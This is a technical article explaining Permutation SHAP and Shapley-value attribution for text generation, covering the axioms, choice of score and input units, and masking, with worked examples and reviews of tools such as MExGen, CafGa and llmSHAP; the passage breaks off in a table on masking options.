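# Permutation SHAP for text generation: measuring which input tokens drive a generated word

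## What Permutation SHAP measures

Permutation SHAP explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. When a language model generates a word, the method estimates how much each piece of the input text raised or lowered the model's score for that word. It hides the input, reveals the pieces one at a time in a random order, and records how the score changes at each step. It then averages the changes for each piece over many such orders. These averages approximate Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, a name that dates from 2017.

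Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To generate a new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has already generated. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post on the newsletter Mindful Modeler, therefore treats a language model as a classifier with a very large number of classes. Its example prompt, "Is this the Krusty Krab?", has eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. The most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of about −1.02, or a probability of roughly 36%.

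Explaining this output starts with choosing a target, here the token "No", and a score, here its log-probability. Permutation SHAP then gives each of the eight input tokens a number for how far its presence moved the score from a base value, which is the score when every token is masked. Masking a token means making it absent, for instance by deleting or replacing it. The number is positive if the token raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The same prompt with "Yes" as the target would give different numbers.

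A large SHAP value for a token shows that the token pushed the model towards its answer, but not that it was a good reason for giving that answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, demonstrated this with a neural network that they let overfit a dataset whose features had nothing to do with the classes. The network was right only half the time, no better than guessing, but their explanations still reflected what it had learned.

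### Why masking one token at a time is not enough

Leave-one-out measures each token's influence by masking the token, keeping everything else, and recording how far the score falls. It needs only one extra model run per token, but it fails when the prompt repeats information.

Suppose a prompt gives an invoice total in three places and then asks for the total. The model needs only one of the three copies to answer correctly. A number often takes up several tokens, so each copy is treated as a unit, a piece of the input that is masked as a whole and gets one value. For simplicity, let the score be 1 when at least one copy is visible and 0 when none is. If only the first copy is masked, the score stays at 1, so the measured effect is 0. The same holds for each of the others. Leave-one-out therefore gives 0 to all three copies, although the model could not answer correctly if all three were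 masked.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a smaller version of this case to criticize the general explanation methods of their day, which altered one feature at a time. The result of (1 OR 1) is 1, and hiding either value alone doesn't change it, so each value looks irrelevant.

Leave-one-out can also overstate effects. If the model needs three separate facts and fails when any of them is missing, masking each fact alone lowers the score by the full point, so the three effects add up to 3 when there was only 1 to explain. In both cases, a unit's effect depends on which other units are visible, but leave-one-out measures that effect only when all the others are visible.

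### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The Shapley value takes in every setting. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ units that one can mask. A coalition $S$ is the set of units left visible in one run of the model, and $v(S)$ is the score from that run. So $v(N)$ is the score with the full input and $v(\emptyset)$ is the base value. The marginal contribution of unit $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is the change in the score when $i$ becomes visible as well:

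$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A unit has one marginal contribution for each coalition it could join, and the remaining problem is how to average them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the solution in a form convenient for calculation. Line the players up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let each join the players who stand before them. A player's value is the expected change on joining. For tokens:

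$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi)) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the units, and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in $\pi$.

In this example with invented scores, the prompt is "The capital of France is", the target is "Paris", and only "capital" and "France" can be masked. Suppose the log-probability of "Paris" is −8 with both masked, −6 with only "capital" visible, −4 with only "France" visible, and −0.5 with both visible. If "France" is revealed first, it adds 4 and "capital" then adds 3.5. If "capital" is revealed first, it adds 2 and "France" then adds 5.5. The Shapley value of "France" is the average of 4 and 5.5, which is 4.75, and that of "capital" is the average of 3.5 and 2, which is 2.75. They sum to 7.5, the total increase from −8 to −0.5.

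Many orders put the same coalition in front of a given unit, so one can also sum over coalitions and weight each by how often it turns up. The members of $S$ can stand before $i$ in $|S|!$ arrangements, and the remaining units can stand after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ arrangements. That gives the subset formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

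The two formulas give the same number for every unit. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, write the weight as $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$. This form shows that every coalition size gets a total weight of $1/n$, shared equally among the coalitions of that size. For the eight tokens of the Krusty Krab prompt, the empty coalition alone has a weight of 1/8, the same as the combined weight of the 35 three-token coalitions that a given token could join. So a good part of each value comes from inputs with nearly everything masked, which look very little like ordinary text. This is one reason the masking method matters so much.

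The exact calculation soon becomes impossible as prompts get longer. Eight tokens form 256 coalitions, and 100 tokens form about $10^{30}$. Permutation SHAP instead samples token orders and averages each token's marginal contributions over them.

Each of the three copies of the invoice total now gets a value of 1/3. In any order, the copy that appears first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the later ones add nothing, and each copy comes first in a third of the orders. The subset formula gives the same value, because a copy adds to the score only when it joins the empty coalition, which has weight $0!\,2!/3! = 1/3$. The rest of the prompt does not change this result if it has no effect on the score, because placing other units between the copies leaves each copy's chance of being first among the three unchanged.

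Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, 1 OR 1, works the same way with a different base value. They treat a hidden input as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so when both inputs are hidden, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is divided equally between the two inputs, so each gets 1/8.

One of Shapley's own examples covers a mixed case. Some players hold a left glove, others hold a right glove, and only a complete pair is worth a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the holder of the left glove gets 2/3 of the dollar and each holder of a right glove gets 1/6. A prompt has the same structure when it contains one indispensable instruction and two copies of the number the instruction asks for.

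| Which units the model needs | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three copies | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All of three separate facts | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| An instruction and either of two copies | 1 for the instruction, 0 for each copy | 2/3 for the instruction, 1/6 for each copy |

Each unit gets a Shapley value of 1/3 whether the three units are interchangeable copies or indispensable facts, even though the model behaves in opposite ways in the two cases when one unit is deleted. The value therefore does not predict the effect of deleting a unit. Leave-one-out measures that effect correctly, but it cannot divide the result among the units.

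The two cases tie because very different interactions can add up to the same Shapley value. An interaction is the part of the score that arises only when two or more units are visible together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that a unit's Shapley value equals its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Three indispensable facts have no effect singly or in pairs, and one interaction of size 1 among all three, so each gets 1/3. Three copies have an effect of 1 each, an interaction of −1 for every pair (because a second copy adds nothing) and one of +1 for the trio. Each copy belongs to two pairs and the trio, so its value is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

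### The four axioms

One could average marginal contributions in other ways, for example by giving every coalition the same weight. The usual argument for Shapley's weights is that they are the only ones that satisfy four axioms at once. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list these axioms, as do Mayer and Wüthrich, and each axiom has a plain meaning for tokens.

- Efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The values of all the tokens add up to the difference between the score with the full prompt and the score with everything masked.
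- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. Two tokens that could stand in for each other in every coalition get equal values, though the same word in two places often fails this test, because a model may react to it differently in each place.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ that does not contain $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A token that never changes the score, whatever else is visible, gets exactly 0.
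- Linearity: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$, and multiplying the score by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant. The log-probability of a fixed two-token answer is the sum of two log-probabilities, so a prompt token's value for the answer is the sum of its values for the two answer tokens.

Under the dummy axiom, a token that never changes the score gets 0. The converse does not hold, because a token can also get 0 by raising the score in some coalitions and lowering it by the same amount in others.

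Efficiency follows from averaging over orders. Within a complete order, the steps lead from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$ without a gap, so they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Averaging over any number of complete orders preserves this sum. A correct total is therefore no sign that the individual values are accurate, since the total is already correct after one order. The term "additivity" has two meanings in this literature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use it for the rule about adding two games together, which is part of linearity, while the documentation of the SHAP software library uses it for efficiency. The second usage is the common one in work on SHAP, where efficiency is also called "local accuracy".

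The list of axioms varies. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, Shapley's original list had three, with no separate dummy axiom. His efficiency axiom applied to any coalition $T$ that determines the outcome by itself, meaning $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$, and required the members of $T$ to share all of $v(T)$. Adding a player to $T$ preserves this property and leaves the total unchanged, so the added player gets 0.

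In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a different set of three properties: local accuracy, missingness (a feature absent from the original input gets 0) and consistency. Consistency means that if a token's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its value must also be at least as large.

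Every version of the theorem takes the score function $v$ as given. Once researchers choose what to score and how to mask, only one set of values satisfies the axioms. The axioms don't determine those choices, so two researchers who mask differently will get different values from the same model and prompt. People also disagree about whether these are the right axioms to require of an explanation.

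### Where the method comes from

Shapley set out his value in a 1951 memorandum for the RAND Corporation and a 1953 paper. He wrote about games and markets in which the players were people with something to trade or withhold. One can work out the values by hand for small or very regular games, as he did for a landlord and his peasants, but large games without such regularity have too many coalitions.

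Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, estimated the value from a sample, so that the computation grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko credit them with an algorithm based on the average over orders.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper is usually credited with extending Shapley values from games to predictions, for instance in the book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. The paper treated the features of one input as the players and the model's prediction as the winnings. Their earlier work had retrained the classifier on every subset of the features, which was slow and required the training data. In 2010 they instead drew a random order, filled the hidden features with random values, and recorded how the prediction changed when the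 feature in question took on its real value. They tested this on eight kinds of classifier and 23 datasets. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, but a single explanation for a dataset with 279 features could take more than an hour. They concluded that the method was less suitable for models with several hundred features. A moderately long prompt has that many tokens, so the number of model runs remains a practical concern when applying the method to text.

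Štrumbelj and Kononenko returned to the subject in 2014 with a paper on explaining both whole models and individual predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, extends their method to cover other explanation techniques. In a 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee named the approach SHAP. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one effect per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the standard that such methods should approximate.

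Permutation SHAP's procedure of sampling orders is older than the name SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the name, listed the procedure among known techniques as "Shapley sampling values". Their own new general-purpose method was Kernel SHAP, which obtains the values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the scores of many coalitions. They reported that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling for similar accuracy. In 2025, however, Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two approaches mathematically and favored the permutation version.

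Many users will first use the method through the SHAP library, a Python package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. Its permutation explainer goes through each random order of the features forward and then backward. Version 0.36.0 moved masking into a separate module, according to the release notes reposted as *pypi shap 0.36.0*. Version 0.37.0 added the first explainer for text and images that works with any model, in beta, according to *pypi shap 0.37.0*. The library is still under active development, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0 as released on 28 May 2026.

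### What the permutation rearranges

In Permutation SHAP, the permutation is the order in which the units become visible. Every word keeps its place in the text, although the name might suggest that the words are shuffled.

The random order determines when each word becomes visible, but the visible words keep their original order in the sentence. Suppose the sentence is "The dog bit the man" and the random order begins with "bit", then "man", then "dog". If masking deletes hidden words, the model receives "bit", then "bit man", then "dog bit man". It never receives "man bit dog", although "man" became visible before "dog". If masking replaces each hidden word with a blank, the visible words also keep their original spacing. Word order is preserved whether words are being revealed or hidden. The R function *permshap* does both, starting with all features switched on, switching them off one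 at a time in the order of the permutation, and then switching them back on.

Permutation feature importance is a different method with a similar name. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples in a dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. It needs many examples and their correct answers, both of which are listed as required inputs in Seldon's documentation for *permutation importance*. It gives each feature one number, which measures how much the model's performance across the whole dataset depends on that feature. Permutation SHAP needs one prompt and one target but no correct answer, and its values apply only to that prompt.

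Permuted language modelling is a training method in which a model learns to predict the tokens of a text in random orders instead of always from left to right. Permutation SHAP explains a model that has already been trained, by any method, without changing its weights.

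## Choosing the score and the units of input

The Shapley axioms don't determine which number to explain or which pieces of text get a value, so a user of Permutation SHAP has to choose both before masking anything.

### Probability, log-probability, log-odds or logit

For every token $t$ in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a raw score $z_t$, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the log-probability and log-odds follow from those:

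$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}$$

The raw logit can be misleading as a score on its own. Adding 3 to every logit raises the target's logit by 3 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An input unit that shifts all the logits equally would therefore get credit even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

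A probability score can change little even when an unlikely word becomes many times more likely. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the word 100 times more likely, but adds about as much to the score as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. In log-probability, the first rise is 4.6 and the second is 0.02. Log-probability changes little near certainty, where going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009, compared with 2.3 in log-odds. For unlikely words, log-probability and log-odds are almost the same because $1-p_t$ is close to 1.

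The choice also affects whether two tokens seem to interact. In this invented example, the prompt is "It was raining, so Maria opened her", the target is "umbrella", and only "raining" and "opened" can be masked.

| Score | Both masked | Only "raining" visible | Only "opened" visible | Both visible | Value of "raining" | Value of "opened" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.225 | 0.27 |
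| Log-probability | −4.61 | −3.22 | −2.30 | −0.92 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −3.18 | −2.20 | −0.41 | 1.60 | 2.59 | 0.37 |

"Raining" multiplies the probability by 4 and "opened" multiplies it by 10, regardless of which comes first. In log-probability, each word therefore adds a fixed amount and there is no interaction. In probability, "raining" adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, and the interaction makes up most of the total rise of 0.39. The model is the same in all three rows, so saying that two words reinforce each other means little without specifying the score. The choice of score also affects the computation, because a single order of unmasking gives the exact values when there are no interactions. Otherwise, the values depend on the order, and one has to average over many orders.

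*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses log-probabilities partly because they tend to respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. Log-probability is a sensible default, and log-odds is the alternative when the model assigns its answer a probability close to 1.

### One next token, several candidates, or a contrast

The simplest target is the single next token. One model run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the same runs can explain many candidates at once. *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, a notebook for the SHAP library, does this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the prompt "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". It treats the top 100 next tokens as separate classes and computes SHAP values for each in log-odds. By default, the library's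 top-k scoring takes 10 candidates, chosen from the model's predictions for the unmasked prompt and kept the same while the masking varies. Users can also supply their own set of tokens.

For "cave", the first candidate on the list, the log-odds rise from −12.57 with everything masked (a probability of about 3.5 in a million) to −2.91 with the full prompt (5%). The final "a" gets a SHAP value of 4.80, "in" 2.87 and "living" 1.27, while "unic" and "orns", the two halves of "unicorns", get 0.46 and 0.74. "Discovered" gets −0.30. The notebook lets the library choose the algorithm, so these values may not come from the permutation explainer, but the scoring works the same way even if they don't.

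"In" and the final "a" together account for 7.67 of the 9.66 points. They probably do so by calling for a noun that names a place, which would raise "forest" and "desert" as well. To find out why the model prefers a cave to a forest, one can explain the difference between the two candidates' scores:

$$\log p_{\text{cave}} - \log p_{\text{forest}} = z_{\text{cave}} - z_{\text{forest}}$$

When the score is the difference in log-probability between two candidate words, the softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels, so raw logits give the same score. Shapley values are linear in the score, so each unit's value for the contrast is its value for the first word minus its value for the second. For example, if "keys" in the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" has a value of 1.2 for "are" and −0.9 for "is", it gets 2.1 in the contrast. If "to" has a value of 0.8 for both, it gets 0. A unit that lowers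 the scores of both candidates still gets a positive value if it lowers the second more, so a positive value does not show that the unit made the first word more likely.

### Words of several tokens

The GPT-2 list includes "subter", presumably the beginning of "subterranean". Explaining the whole word takes teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed output text and reading the score it gives each token, instead of letting it generate freely. If the word consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ and $x$ is the prompt with some units masked, the log-probability of the word is

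$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose that, given the full prompt, the model assigns "subter" a log-probability of −5.2 and then "ranean" −0.1, for a total of −5.3. With everything masked, the log-probabilities are −11.0 and −0.3, for a total of −11.3. The prompt raised the word's log-probability by 6.0, and 5.8 of that increase was on "subter", because once the model has that token, there isn't much left for the prompt to determine.

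Teacher forcing keeps the target output the same in every run, even where the model would never have written it, so its scores can be compared across masked prompts. Under free generation, a masked prompt often leads the model to write something else. The SHAP library has a class for teacher forcing, documented as applying softmax to the logits and returning the log-odds of each token in the fixed output. Users can also write the target output themselves, as SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* does with the sentence "They love their vodka!"

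For a word that spans several tokens, log-probabilities are a better score than log-odds because summing them over the tokens gives the log-probability of the whole word. Log-odds do not add up in this way.

### A whole response: a table or one number

One way to explain a longer response is token by token. For its Krusty Krab prompt, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes explaining "No", appending it to the prompt, then explaining the comma that follows while leaving "No" unmasked, and so on. Eight input tokens and six output tokens give 48 values.

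Such tables grow quickly. In SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, the summarization model DistilBART condenses a news article into one sentence about the new chairman of the Welsh Rugby Union. The summary has 26 tokens and the article is split into about 30 spans, so a full table holds around 800 values. The library's partition explainer, which works with nested spans of text, computed them. This detail can be useful, because a single number for the whole summary would not show which spans affect a particular word. For the word "New", the log-odds rise from −6.11 to −1.22, and the largest value, 1.06, belongs to a span about the chairman "succeeding deposed David Pickering", which is a sensible source for the word.

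The alternative is to explain the log-probability of the whole text, either summed or averaged over its tokens. For a fixed response, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the units identically. Averaging matters when comparing responses of different lengths. The average is also the negative logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* covers both perplexity and logits.

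If the table holds log-probabilities, then by linearity, summing an input unit's values across all output tokens gives its value for the summed score. The sum can hide effects that cancel. For example, an input sentence that raises the log-probability of one claim in the response by 2 and lowers that of another by 2 gets a value of 0. A compromise is to sum over only the output tokens that state the claim in question, such as a name or an amount.

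Prompt units often get small values for later output tokens because the earlier tokens already determine the later ones, as "subter" determines "ranean". The prompt may still have influenced those later tokens through the earlier ones. The summed score includes that influence because it also covers the earlier tokens.

### MExGen: scores and units for long inputs

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen to explain summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text. Its algorithms differ from Permutation SHAP, but using it also requires choosing a score and the units of input, and the paper compares the options in unusual detail.

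MExGen uses a "scalarizer" to turn a response into a number. Of the six scalarizers, only Log Prob needs the model's probabilities. The others compare the response the model generates from the masked input with the original response.

| Scalarizer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original response's tokens, with teacher forcing |
| Sim | Cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses, which represent each text as a list of numbers |
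| BERT | BERTScore, which matches the tokens of the two responses by their meaning in context |
| BART | Average log-probability that a second language model gives the original response after reading the new one |
| SUMM | Much the same as BART, with a summarization model as the second model |
| Log NLI | Log-odds that each response follows from the other, according to a model trained to judge entailment |

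Values from the text-only scalarizers correlate more strongly with one another than with those from Log Prob. For DistilBART's summaries, the rank correlation is 0.95 between BART and SUMM, 0.91 between BERT and Sim, and 0.43 to 0.58 between Log Prob and the other five. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested explanations from each scalarizer on measures based on the others. A scalarizer generally did best on its own measure, but Log Prob did well on all of them, so they recommend log-probabilities when they are available. Among the text-only options, BERT came closest to Log Prob.

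MExGen first computes a value for each input sentence, then splits the few highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and computes the values again, keeping the other sentences whole. For question answering, it splits only the top sentence. For summaries, it splits up to three sentences with DistilBART, or the top quarter with larger models, into phrases of at most ten words. This limits the number of model runs, but a sentence that ranks low in the first round is never split.

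The values then come from leave-one-out or from one of two other algorithms, and all three mask units by deleting them:

- C-LIME fits a linear regression to runs in which at most two or three units are missing, with about five or ten runs per unit.
- L-SHAP averages a unit's marginal contributions as in the Shapley formula, but deletes at most two of its near neighbors along with it.

The automated test deleted the highest-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how far the score fell along the way. A larger area under the curve of this drop means the method ranked the influential text higher. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's partition explainer, which got at least as many model runs. The summaries covered articles from the news datasets XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and the questions came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.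 Each row of results uses 500 or 1,000 examples.

| Task and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
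| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, but leave-one-out did almost as well as the more elaborate C-LIME and L-SHAP. The test removes a small part of the full text, much as leave-one-out does, and C-LIME and L-SHAP also use inputs close to the full text. Shapley values also depend on coalitions with almost everything masked, so much of what they measure does not improve their score on this test.

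MExGen also did better than asking the model to rank the parts of its own input. With Granite-3.3-8B and log-probabilities, C-LIME scored 18.9 on XSUM, compared with 9.5 for the model's own ranking, and 17.3 versus 7.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3 with the BART scalarizer on CNN/Daily Mail, at 14.1 versus 13.5.

In the user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at one technology company compared highlighted versions of XSUM articles. When asked which version better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the BERT version and 35% chose the Log Prob version. They also preferred the BERT version, by 64% to 31%. C-LIME beat L-SHAP on both questions (p = 0.011 and p = 0.007), although the two had performed almost identically in the automated test. C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly in the user study, although PartitionSHAP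 had performed much worse in the automated test. Participants preferred mixed sentence and phrase highlights to sentence highlights alone by 56% to 44%, but this difference was not significant either.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the result for BERT to mean that having only text may in some cases make explanations no worse. That seems too generous, because the participants saw articles, summaries and highlights, so they could judge whether an explanation looked plausible but not whether it matched what the model had done.

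### When the provider gives no log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its log-probabilities, but the provider of a closed model decides what to return. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, written after the release of GPT-5, reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned only those of the most likely tokens. These models now have successors, and access can differ between models from the same provider, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the only reliable source is the documentation for the specific model.

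A list of the most likely tokens is often too short, because masking can push the target off the list. The log-probability of the last token listed is then only an upper bound on the target's. An interface that returns log-probabilities for the input text is more useful, because it can score the target response once that response is appended to the prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues got Granite's log-probabilities through such an interface by requesting zero new tokens.

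If the provider returns only text, one can estimate a probability by sampling several responses. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) request ten responses for each masked prompt, check each against a rule such as "contains the word no", and use the share that pass as the score. Ten responses give a coarse estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16 when the true probability is 0.5. Halving that error takes four times as many responses. A response with a probability of 1% fails to appear in ten attempts about 90% of the time, and its estimated probability is then 0, which has no logarithm.

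A text-similarity score needs only one response per coalition. MExGen's text-only scalarizers work this way, as does TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for tokens by random sampling. But the score also depends on wording. In an illustration by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, it falls from 1.0 to 0.4 when "She was born and raised in Houston" becomes "She was born in Houston", although the birthplace is the same.

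The rugby example also has a text-only version, in which a similarity model approximates the log-odds. For the word "New", the value of the span about David Pickering falls from 1.06 to 0.26, and a span about three players who joined a Paris club has the highest value, 0.33. SHAP presents this as a demonstration and doesn't compare the two versions, but the model's own log-odds give a more believable source for "New".

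### What random sampling does to the axioms

Log-probabilities under teacher forcing involve no random choice of words, but scores based on generated text usually do, because most applications sample words from the model's probabilities. The same coalition can then get two different scores. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) compared four ways of computing the values and worked out which axioms still hold when scores vary like this.

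| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula with a new response each time a coalition comes up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula with one stored response per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of neighboring units | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Additivity, or efficiency, fails in the first row because each intermediate coalition enters the formula both with a plus sign and with a minus sign. The two normally cancel, but two separate responses from the same coalition may have different scores. Take two units, A and B, with a score of 0.2 when both are masked, 0.5 with only B visible and 1.0 with both visible. Suppose the coalition with only A visible scores 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second. Then

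$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 - 0.5) = 0.45, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 - 0.4) = 0.45$$

The values sum to 0.90, but the score rose by only 0.80. Storing the first response and reusing its score of 0.6 lowers $\phi_B$ to 0.35, which brings the sum to 0.80.

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the dummy axiom in the first row apply only if the sampled responses produce the equal scores that the axioms require, as Naudot and colleagues explain. A token with no effect on the model's behavior will usually get a small value instead of exactly 0, because the scores differ slightly at random. Naudot and colleagues set linearity aside because they never combine scores.

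Storing responses restores additivity and reduces the number of model runs, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. An unrepresentative response stays in the cache and affects every value computed from it. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored responses can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several responses per coalition reduces the noise, and storing the averages preserves additivity.

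Permutation SHAP avoids this failure within a single order if each run's score is used as both the end of one step and the start of the next. The intermediate scores then cancel in the sum, whatever they are. Over several orders, the values sum to the average full-prompt score minus the average score with everything masked, even if those scores vary between orders. The individual values still contain sampling noise.

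### Tokens, words, phrases or sentences

Tokens are the default units, but splitting a name into more tokens can raise its total value. Suppose an answer requires a three-token name and a one-token date, and the score is 1 if all four tokens are visible and 0 otherwise. With tokens as units, each gets 1/4, so the name gets 3/4. If the name is one unit, the name and the date get 1/2 each. Grouping tokens can change their total only through interactions that involve at least two tokens in the group and at least one unit outside it. The two halves of "unicorns" had values of 0.46 and 0.74, but the whole word as one unit would not necessarily get their sum, 1.20.

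Whole words and names are therefore better units than tokens for most questions. For long texts, using sentences or paragraphs saves many model runs but doesn't show which part of a sentence mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find phrase boundaries with a grammatical parser. CafGa, the tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users draw the boundaries themselves, starting from words, sentences or paragraphs, and then estimates the values with Kernel SHAP.

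In one worked example, GPT-4o-mini decides not to recommend a restaurant to a customer. With sentences as units, the two highest values went to the sentences that held the relevant facts, but it was unclear which words in them mattered. The user then made smaller pieces, such as "signature" and "only dish", into separate units. The new values showed that the model had responded to the fact that the restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, which the customer would not eat because it is raw. The explanation's faithfulness score, from a test that removes the highest-valued text first, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

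Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four machine-learning experts then compared some of these with automatic ones. The experts rated the human-made explanation most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Each expert judged only ten sets, so the percentages are rough. Letting users choose the units is also risky, because someone who expects a certain phrase to matter can keep regrouping the text until that phrase stands out. Boyle and colleagues show the faithfulness score partly to guard against this, but concede the check is somewhat circular, because both the explanation and the test rely on removing text.

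### What stays visible throughout

Some of the input must stay unmasked in every run. Chat models take input in a fixed format, with markers at the start and end of each message, and masking those markers would measure the model's response to a broken format. Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep them visible, along with punctuation, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and labels such as "Context:". For question answering, they also keep the question visible. Naudot and colleagues mask only a patient's symptoms and keep the rest of the sentence.

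Which parts of the input to keep fixed depends on what one wants to know. CafGa has separate fields for the fixed template and the text to explain. For questions about a passage, Boyle and colleagues put the question in the template. To find errors in a prompt, they made the instructions and examples maskable and fixed only the new case. A system prompt should also be maskable if one wants to know whether the model follows it.

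Fixed text gets no SHAP value, and its influence goes into the base value. Suppose the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" stays visible and the passage about her is masked. A model that learned the answer in training may give "Houston" a log-probability of −0.3. If the passage raises this to −0.1, the SHAP values of its units sum to only 0.2, however clearly one of them states the answer.

The text the model has already generated normally stays visible as well, since the score for the next token is conditioned on it. One can make this text maskable to measure how much the model relies on its own earlier words. When the scored token is "ranean", nearly all the credit would then go to "subter", leaving very little for the prompt.

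## Masking some tokens while keeping the others

The Shapley formula needs a score for every coalition, but a language model accepts only a sequence of tokens, and an ordinary vocabulary has no token that means "this word is absent". Anyone using Permutation SHAP therefore has to decide what the model receives in place of the masked words.

### One coalition, six possible inputs

Suppose the prompt is "Anna poured hot tea into her", the target is "cup", and each word is one token. The coalition is "Anna", "tea" and "her", so the tokens to mask are "poured", "hot" and "into".

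| Option | What the model receives | Position of "tea" | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Anna poured hot tea into her | 4 | Nothing |
| One placeholder per word | Anna ... ... tea ... her | 4 | Broken grammar, added dots |
| Merged placeholders | Anna ... tea ... her | 3 | The same, and the number of missing words is lost |
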